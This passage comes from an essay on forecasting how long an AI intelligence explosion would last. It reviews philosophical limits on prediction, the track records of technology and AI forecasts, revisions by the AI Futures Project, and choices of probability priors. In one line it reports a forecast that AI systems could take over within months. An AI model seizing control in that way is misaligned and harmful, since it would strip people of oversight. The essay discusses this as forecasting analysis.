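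Rescher also described a trade-off between precision and confidence. Someone looking at a tree may be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet tall, and completely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards. Similarly, a forecaster could say with almost no risk of being wrong that an intelligence explosion would take more than a minute and less than a million years, but a forecast narrow enough to be useful would carry more risk.

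Rescher doubted that anyone could predict the content of future science, but he proposed a law for its pace: the number of first-rate discoveries rises with the logarithm of the total effort, so each tenfold increase in effort brings the same number of new ones. A research community of constant size would need another 90 years to match the number of first-rate discoveries it made between its first and tenth years, and then another 900 to make as many again. This pattern resembles the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. Like an insurer's forecast, the law predicts an overall rate without predicting individual events. It may not hold once AI systems multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold, but the philosophical arguments against predicting discoveries are no reason to reject it in advance.

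Rescher was more sceptical that we can judge how much remains to be discovered. Geologists can estimate how much gold is left in the ground because they know the size of the Earth, but we have no comparable way to estimate how much knowledge is left. Davidson and Houlden had the same difficulty estimating the limits of software, because nobody can survey software that hasn't been written.

### Atomic energy, flight and fusion

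Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge also rules out predicting that some knowledge will never come. It therefore counts as much against a scientist who declares something impossible as against one who promises it by a certain date. Popper didn't always apply this caution himself. Maynard Smith quotes and disputes his suggestion that the origin of life might be beyond scientific understanding "perhaps for ever".

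Atomic energy is the best-known case of a mistaken dismissal. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reasons, since experimenters split atoms by firing particles at them, most of which missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Robert Millikan, another Nobel laureate, had also thought it highly improbable that the atom held much usable energy.

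The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. He later recalled thinking of a way around the problem soon afterwards, while crossing a London street. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could split further atoms, and the reaction would sustain itself. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but he did not allow for one that nobody had thought of yet.

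Szilard's idea also shows a limit of MacIntyre's argument. Szilard described the crucial discovery in advance, as an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs, without knowing which element it was. He worked on the problem for five years and tried several of the wrong elements, then gave up and, on 21 December 1938, asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. The first reactor started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

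Wilbur Wright misjudged how long his own work would take. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903, a little over two years later, so his estimate was about twenty times too long. After a disappointing season with their gliders, they had built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. Wright couldn't have allowed for these results in 1901 because he didn't have them yet. This fits Popper's claim that no predictor can predict its own future results, and in this case the date of the first flight depended on the wind tunnel results.

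Fusion power has taken much longer than predicted. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Physicists already knew that fusion powers the Sun, and the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But confining the extremely hot gas in which fusion takes place was much harder than they had expected. In December 2022, 67 years after Bhabha's prediction, an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was still far from generating usable power.

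People can know what a future invention will look like and still badly misjudge when it will arrive. In 1955, physicists could describe the fusion reactors they wanted to build in considerable detail, but their estimates of when they would succeed were wrong by decades. Forecasters of transistor progress did much better, even though they knew almost nothing about the coming inventions. They could extrapolate from the chip industry's long record of small improvements, whereas fusion researchers had to overcome a few large obstacles whose difficulty they could discover only by trying.

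These three cases show that an unforeseen discovery or obstacle can make a development take several times longer or shorter than forecast, even when the forecaster knows the subject as well as anyone. Three cases are too few to estimate how often experts are wrong, particularly as people remember these forecasts because they failed.

### Vinge's argument about smarter minds

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a different reason for expecting prediction to fail, which is that minds more intelligent than the forecaster will be making the discoveries. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes an early version of this argument from January 1983, in which Vinge compared the creation of such minds to the centre of a black hole. The metaphor comes from physics. In a passage quoted by the Long Now Foundation, Stephen Hawking says that the ability to predict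 the future breaks down at a singularity. Vinge's singularity is therefore a limit on human understanding, and either it or the finite-time singularity of the growth equation could occur without the other.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", yet he expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He based this on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while people can try out actions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could simulate actions even faster would speed up progress again. This reasoning is itself a model, so if all models fail at the singularity, it fails too. Vinge partly recognised this difficulty, writing that he had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two, or a day or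 two, afterwards.

His essay also distinguishes a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is like a human mind but runs faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is better in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of thinking. A forecaster can estimate how long weakly superhuman minds would take by converting research time into calendar time. A mind that runs a million times as fast as a person's gets through a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. This conversion fails for strongly superhuman minds, because no amount of human work may be equivalent to theirs. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts from weak superhumanity, for which a duration can be calculated.

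In September 1998 members of an email discussion list pressed Vinge on how literally he meant that the future was unknowable. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean it literally, and turned to the separate question of timing. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, restated the claim more modestly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) argued that even if people were like ants compared with such minds, they might predict some of what those minds would do, as ants can with humans.

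Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar reply with a chess example. Yudkowsky can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, Yudkowsky's guess for either player's next move would be the best move he could find himself. But he can still predict that Kasparov will probably win. Someone who knows what a more intelligent agent wants can therefore often predict the outcome without predicting the agent's actions.

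Even if some things about future discoveries can be predicted, it doesn't follow that we can predict how long they will take. People can say roughly how long a chess game will last because players have recorded millions of games. They also know that winning is possible. In noughts and crosses, no amount of intelligence will beat a careful opponent, who can always force a draw. AI systems researching how to build better AI will presumably succeed if it is possible and their methods are good enough. How much better AI can get, and how many experiments that takes, depend partly on facts about the world that greater intelligence can't change.

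### How far the arguments apply to durations

One mathematical result does concern durations. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical method can determine, for every statement in formal logic, whether it has a proof. Suppose a general method could calculate the longest time a computer would need to find a proof if one existed. The computer could search for that long, and if it found nothing, there would be no proof. This would settle every case, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. So no general method can put an upper limit on how long such searches take, even though every step follows fixed rules.

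The result rules out a method that works for every problem, but a particular problem may still have an easily calculated limit. It therefore doesn't establish that the length of an intelligence explosion is unpredictable in the same sense. It does show that even a forecaster who fully understood how AI researchers work could not always calculate when they would finish.

In practice, setting an upper limit on how long an intelligence explosion would take requires knowing a way to complete it. If engineers already know how to expand chip production tenfold in eight years, and nothing disrupts their work, a new idea can only shorten the time, because they can ignore any idea that would slow them down. No one knows a complete route to AI that far surpasses every human expert, so there is no such upper limit on the time to reach it. Lower limits are fragile because a discovery can remove the step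 they depend on. If a training run takes three months, that is the minimum time to improve AI only until someone finds a way to do it without a training run.

A forecaster can still make an estimate that assumes no surprises, and then allow for the chance of one. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent chance that the explosion lasts between one and three years if no unforeseen discovery or obstacle dominates. If the chance of such a surprise is one in three, the overall probability of that range is at least 60 per cent, and higher if some of the surprising cases also fall inside it. The philosophical arguments show that nobody can work out the chance of a surprise by listing all the possible ones, because a complete list would include ideas that no one has had. They don't show how large the chance is, so the forecaster has to estimate it from how often, and how badly, earlier forecasts went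 wrong.

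## The record of long-range forecasts of technology and AI

Checking how old forecasts turned out is one way to find out how often surprises upset them. Researchers have scored several large sets of long-range predictions, and the share judged correct in each set ranges from 3 per cent to more than three quarters. Much of the difference comes from whose predictions they collected and what they counted as correct. Nearly all the scores measure whether something happened by a certain date, not how long a process took.

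### Scored lists of predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

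The judges gave their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of their lowest to the forecast of human hibernation. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in every other field. Albright suggested that steady trends such as Moore's law may have made computing easier to predict.

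Kahn and Wiener got 45 out of 100 bold predictions right over 33 years, which is respectable, but they seem to have expected far more. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. That sentence is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, used a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations to help interpret it. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83 per cent. They must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that, so they were badly overconfident.

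The scale also gives little information about timing. A mark of 3 meant "not yet", so an invention that arrived in 2003 and one that is still a century away could get the same mark.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to every date would not have helped. *Futurism's Track Record*, which relies on a wide but informal reading of old predictions, instead suggests that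 futurists are fairly good at judging what will be feasible but often expect it too soon.

Forecasts of military technology have been unusually accurate. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about the equipment that armed forces would have by 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned vehicles. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined. However, armed forces develop equipment slowly. Kott explains in War on the Rocks that a major system often takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. Much of the equipment of 2020 must already have been in development in the 1990s, which probably made it easier to predict, whereas an intelligence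 explosion would not follow such a schedule.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 political and economic predictions from 284 experts over some twenty years. The predictions came with probabilities, so he could compare the experts' confidence with the results. On average the experts failed to beat simple rules such as extending the current trend, and about five years ahead their accuracy fell close to chance. Tetlock and his colleagues later examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. These results concern politics, but they are relevant to an intelligence explosion because a government's decision to halt AI training could lengthen it as much as any technical obstacle.

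### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test past forecasts that resembled those about advanced AI, without favouring forecasters known for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the three leading science fiction writers of their time. The firm Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions for accuracy and difficulty. Almost all were about events at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein about 35 per cent. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and far from obvious, but not by Heinlein, whose correct predictions included one that there would be no time travel. His overall verdict was the title of his article, *The track record of futurists seems fine*.

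The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those he could score got more than 10 per cent of their predictions right. Kurzweil got 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Luu also added some people he remembered as good predictors, which he acknowledged could bias the comparison. One of them, the software engineer Steve Yegge, got half of his nine predictions right.

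Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they selected different kinds of people. Karnofsky's writers were famous for their stories, while many of Luu's futurists were famous for striking predictions, which are usually less likely to come true. The economist Bryan Caplan, another of Luu's additions, reports winning all 23 of his bets. He mostly bets against people who have taken extreme positions, so his record shows that he chooses his bets well but doesn't show that he could foresee a major change.

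The scoring method matters at least as much. Luu gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9 (50 per cent) for his predictions as written, but would have given him 7 or 8 (more than 75 per cent) for being roughly right about the direction of change. The gap is much wider for Kurzweil. A widely repeated claim puts his accuracy at 86 per cent, but Luu got 7 per cent when he checked the predictions cited to support it.

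Such gaps are possible because many predictions are vague enough that futurists can take credit for anything similar that happens. Futurists can also mention only their successes. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 per cent right has 20 correct ones to advertise. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it. A reader who found only one of these could judge him right or wrong depending on which it was.

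Karnofsky and Luu may both be right about the people they chose. Long-range predictions by thoughtful people are better than guesswork, and a reputation for foresight is poor evidence of accuracy. We can't tell from either result how much to trust a new forecast, because a hit rate means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. Karnofsky makes this point about two other studies, which found accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent.

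Luu's criticism of Kurzweil is especially relevant to an intelligence explosion because Kurzweil assumed that progress would keep accelerating. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. A person's remaining life expectancy would then grow as they aged. According to Luu, life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil expected it to be rising by more than a year every year by 2029, 18 years later than he had predicted in 2001.

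### Dates for advanced AI

Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century was wrong. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't come before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among both experts and non-experts, the most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

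The study is better evidence that expertise didn't help people predict dates than that any particular date is wrong. The failed forecasts don't show that human-level AI is still 20 years away. If it arrives in 2030, people who said "20 years" in 2010 will have been right, although they may have known no more about the date than people who said it in 1970.

More recent surveys have asked larger groups the same question several times. AI Impacts asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

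The wording of the question made a much larger difference. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task better than people. Such machines should be able to do every job, so researchers with a consistent view could not have given both answers.

### What researchers say about an explosion

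Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

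The researchers agreed much less about how it would happen. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. In 16 interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power. Many expected AI to be worse at choosing good research ideas than at carrying them out. They also disagreed widely about when an explosion would happen and how quickly it would unfold. One company researcher compared an explosion to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, because he couldn't see what would lie beyond it.

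The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 86 per cent did not take part. They found ten of the participants through professional contacts and recommendations. People who will discuss intelligence explosions for an hour probably also take them more seriously than most. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which may make them better informed, but their employers have commercial reasons to be optimistic. Academics face the opposite pressure. One said that raising the subject at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

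### How one group's forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast dates, ranges and reasons several times a year, so its revisions are easy to follow. Its milestones include the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep; the Superhuman AI Researcher; and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work.

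In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the group considered 2027 the most likely year for automated coding. Kokotajlo later said the group's timelines had been longer than that even at publication. Both can be true, because a long tail of later possibilities puts the median after the most likely year.

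In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, including 2034 for superintelligence. The group then moved its forecasts earlier three times. The first three rows of the table give medians.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
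| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

Part of the April change came from new data and part from a change of judgement. Because a new model impressed him, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, a plain extrapolation reaches one year about six months before it reaches three.

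In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The method assumes that the gain from AI, defined as the speed-up minus one so that no help counts as zero, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

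The evidence for the starting speed-up was weak. A METR study had measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low. The average in an Anthropic staff survey was 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

In the August forecasts, Kokotajlo gave an 80 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They used the same model, so the 40-year gap between the upper ends of their ranges came largely from different judgements about its inputs.

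In November, all of the group's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say METR's report on Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence.

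### Good updating or a weak model?

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 per cent chance.

A surprise of that size should make a forecaster expect faster progress and trust the model much less. Suppose the forecaster was 90 per cent sure of the model, which gave the observation a 4 per cent chance, and the alternative was a model that predicted faster progress and gave it a 40 per cent chance. After the observation, the alternative is slightly more likely to be right, because 0.1 × 0.4 is more than 0.9 × 0.04.

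The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. It kept using the model, but only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up of 1.7, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. This method keeps only futures to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If the model's structure is wrong, those futures may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027.

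The group also tried five simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's own figures, and one assumes that a software-only explosion will happen, so they are not five independent confirmations. The August update had a similar weakness. Three methods had given similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. But the group used these methods only to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so their agreement was not evidence that the rest of the model was right.

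The surprise may also be smaller than it looks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up was 1.3, in which case AI would have made progress only about 1.24 times as fast. Mowshowitz also criticises the reaction, because he thinks many people who changed their forecasts after the report were catching up with evidence the companies had already provided.

*Case Studies On Forecasting For Innovative Technologies* (2015) found that frequent revisions made forecasts of new health technologies more accurate, so revising a forecast often is not a fault in itself. Revisions are a bad sign if their direction is predictable, because a forecaster who expects in April to choose an earlier date in August should choose that date in April. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row, but three moves that were each equally likely to go either way would all go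 the same way a quarter of the time.

The November revision looks like a reasonable update from a weak model. The group published its ranges in advance, responded quickly to important evidence and acknowledged that its model had failed. But the model did not predict how much AI was speeding up AI research, which matters most for how long an intelligence explosion would take.

The new forecasts may be hard to check. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause in 2027 would leave them untested. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher also depends on what a company would prefer in a situation it may never face.

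### Rival forecasts in late 2026

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts are hard to rank by speed because they concern different events.

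Others, including Naam, expect much slower progress or doubt that there will be an explosion. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement. He wrote that systems in experiments designed to produce it had improved for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had devised every major advance in AI design. He also pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose about fivefold.

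The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 per cent. El Louadi's stronger point is that people were still directing all the research in 2025, but he wrote before the measurements of 2026. AI now does a substantial part of Anthropic's research under human supervision, and progress there has probably sped up. This is still not a self-sustaining explosion, so it doesn't refute his conclusion, but that conclusion is less reassuring about the next few years than it was in 2025.

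### Dates and durations

A forecast can be right about how long an intelligence explosion takes even if it is wrong about when one starts. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo moved his median dates for the Automated Coder and a TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half each, so the gap between them hardly changed.

Other revisions also changed the gap. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI went from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year. According to The Independent, the December 2025 model put automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, so the gap could be several years. By November 2026 the expected gap was short again. If the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 70 per cent, the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 is 50 per cent, and the TED-AI always comes second, then a Superhuman AI Researcher that arrives in 2027 has about a 70 per cent chance of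 being followed by a TED-AI by the end of that year.

Subtracting the median date for one milestone from the median date for another can give the wrong duration. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, automated coding comes in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In the second, they come in 2028 and 2033, and in the third, in 2032 and 2033. The median dates are 2028 and 2033, five years apart, but in two of the three futures the gap is only one year. A forecaster has to estimate the duration directly, and few published forecasts do so.

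Almost nobody has scored forecasts of how long something like an intelligence explosion would take. The trend forecasts that Farmer and Lafond checked come closest, because they can be converted into how long a technology will take to reach a given cost, but none of those technologies carried out research to improve itself. Researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey did forecast the speed of an explosion, by estimating what would happen within two years of machines being able to do every task better than people. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything, and a 20 per cent chance of an explosive increase in global technological progress. Nobody can check these estimates until two years after such machines arrive, which would be 2049 if the 2023 survey's median date is right.

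## What follows from not knowing the duration

Uncertainty about how long an intelligence explosion would take supports a forecast only when combined with an assumption about how probable short and long durations are. Some people conclude from the uncertainty alone that an explosion must be slow or far off, and others conclude that it may be sudden.

### Two inferences from ignorance

Scott Alexander's blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, criticises the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI either, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander notes that people had long reasoned this way about when advanced AI would arrive, and that something can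 happen soon even when nobody has any idea when it will happen.

Nobody can predict how long an intelligence explosion would take, but this implies that it would be long only if most of the probability lies on long durations. It may be sudden, in the sense that nobody has ruled that out. But nobody has ruled out 50 years either, so a short explosion deserves special attention only if its probability is more than negligible.

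Counting the possible outcomes doesn't show how likely each one is. Alexander imagines a huge alien starship approaching Earth. Someone who lists a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everybody, could put the danger at 1 per cent and lower that estimate by adding to the list. It would be the same mistake to give an intelligence explosion of up to 50 years a 2 per cent chance of ending in the first year because that is one year out of 50.

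Alexander's rule of giving a statement a probability of 50 per cent if you know nothing about it doesn't work for durations. If "less than one year" and "less than ten years" both get 50 per cent, the chance of a duration between one and ten years is zero.

### From one month to 50 years

Suppose a forecaster knows only that the explosion will last between one month and 50 years (600 months). If the forecaster gives equal weight to every month in that range, the chance that the explosion lasts less than a year is 11/599, or about 2 per cent.

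The forecaster could instead give equal weight to every doubling of the duration, so that one to two months is as likely as 10 to 20 years. The range contains 9.2 doublings, and 3.6 of them fall within the first year, so the chance of less than a year is about 39 per cent (ln 12 / ln 600).

A third forecaster might give equal weight to every average speed. For a fixed amount of progress, average speed is inversely proportional to duration, so this makes a short explosion very likely.

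| What gets equal weight | Less than 1 year | More than 10 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year of duration | 2% | 80% | 25 years |
| Each doubling of duration | 39% | 25% | 2 years |
| Each unit of average speed | 92% | 0.7% | 2 months |

All three forecasters accept the same limits, and each could claim to favour no outcome. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) explains that someone with only a vague idea of a quantity has an equally vague idea of its inverse and its logarithm, but that giving equal weight to all values of one means giving unequal weight to values of the others.

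These probabilities also depend on the assumed limits on the duration. Lowering the shortest possible duration from one month to one day raises the 39 per cent to 60 but hardly changes the 2 per cent. Raising the longest from 50 years to 500 lowers the 39 per cent to 29 and the 2 per cent to 0.2.

### Whether ignorance can justify a choice

A prior is the probability distribution someone holds before seeing the evidence. For durations, the usual choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives equal weight to each doubling of the duration. *Models of radial velocities and transit light curves* (2017) gives the example of a newly discovered bacterium, which might live for minutes or for weeks. Someone who knows nothing about its lifetime doesn't even know the order of magnitude.

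*Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* derives the prior from the idea that multiplying every duration θ by a constant β should make no difference to what the forecaster believes:

p(θ) = β p(βθ), which gives p(θ) ∝ 1/θ

The probability of a duration between a and b is then proportional to ln(b/a), so it depends only on the ratio of the two.

*Probabilities as Measures of Information* gives different priors for dates and durations. For dates, each year gets equal weight, because beliefs about when an event happens shouldn't depend on where the calendar starts. For durations, each doubling gets equal weight, because beliefs about how long an event lasts shouldn't depend on the unit of time. A forecaster following this rule would use the first prior for the start of an intelligence explosion and the second for its length. But the time from today until the start is also a duration,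 so the rule gives two different priors for the start date.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued for the Jeffreys prior by imagining two people who measure the same time in different units. Both are completely ignorant, he said, so they must use the same formula. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, the philosopher John Norton (2008) replies that if one uses minutes and the other seconds, both know that the number of seconds will be 60 times the number of minutes. Their situations therefore differ slightly, and Jaynes has to rely on the plausible assumption that the difference doesn't matter.

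*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) describes Jeffreys's solution as the most widely accepted, but also widely suspected of violating the basic rules of probability. Its weights between zero and infinity add up to infinity instead of 1. Fixed upper and lower limits solve that problem, but a forecaster needs some knowledge to set them.

Norton concludes that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance. A completely ignorant person would have the same degree of belief in "less than a month", "between a month and a year", "less than a year" and "more than a year". No set of probabilities allows this, because the first two would have to add up to the third, making all four zero. But the last two must add up to one, since the explosion must have some length. Some philosophers instead represent ignorance with a set of distributions. With the three distributions in the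 table, the chance of an explosion shorter than a year would be anywhere from 2 to 92 per cent, which describes the ignorance accurately but gives a planner little help.

What forecasters know about the duration is a better reason to think in doublings than what they don't know. In the feedback models, the duration comes from multiplying and dividing uncertain quantities, such as an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times. Errors in these quantities multiply, so a forecast is more likely to be wrong by some factor than by some number of years. This doesn't show that every doubling is equally likely. But equal weight per year is a strong assumption for someone who claims to know nothing, because it gives the decade from 40 to 50 years a 20 per cent chance, ten times that of the first year.

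The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott tried to derive durations from even less information. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, as Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott assumed that he was not seeing the wall at a special time in its existence. This implied a 50% chance that it would last for between one third of its current age and three times its current age longer, or between two and two thirds and 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years later, within that range.

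Gott's rule also gives a 95 per cent chance that the remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. If the intelligence explosion began in October 2025, it was 14 months old in December 2026 and should last between 11 more days and 45 more years. Even this range has little support. In a 2008 follow-up, Caves argued that both usual derivations of the rule are flawed and that nothing justifies using it indiscriminately. The rule's assumption that we are observing at a random time also looks wrong here, because people are asking about the explosion when it may have just begun.

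### What a usable estimate contains

Ord shows in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* how much a single date leaves out. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, four years away, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks most people who heard "four years" would understand something like three to five. A policymaker who saw the whole distribution would realise that such AI could be a year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that it arrives outside even that range.

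A duration needs the same treatment, together with a definition of its start and end. The forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in November come close to a usable form, with defined milestones, probabilities, a stated condition and the evidence behind the revision. An estimate of the duration in that form might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- **Start and end:** from the first Superhuman AI Researcher to the first AI that can automate all white-collar work.
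- **Probabilities:** 10 per cent for less than three months, 50 per cent for less than 18 months and 75 per cent for less than ten years. The remaining 25 per cent covers longer durations and the chance that AI never gets there.
- **Condition:** no company or government deliberately slows development.
- **What would change it:** if the first two models built by AI researchers take as long to develop as earlier ones did, the median rises to five years.

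Probabilities for several possible durations are more useful than an average duration, which can be infinite. Forecasters who say in advance which observation would be decisive will find it harder to explain away a surprise.

The time that has already passed is also evidence about how long an intelligence explosion will take. If a forecaster gives equal probability to each doubling of the duration between one month and 50 years, the median duration is about two years. If a year passes and the explosion isn't over, the median total rises to about seven years. That leaves about six years to go, three times the median time left at the start.

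### Forecasts that change the outcome

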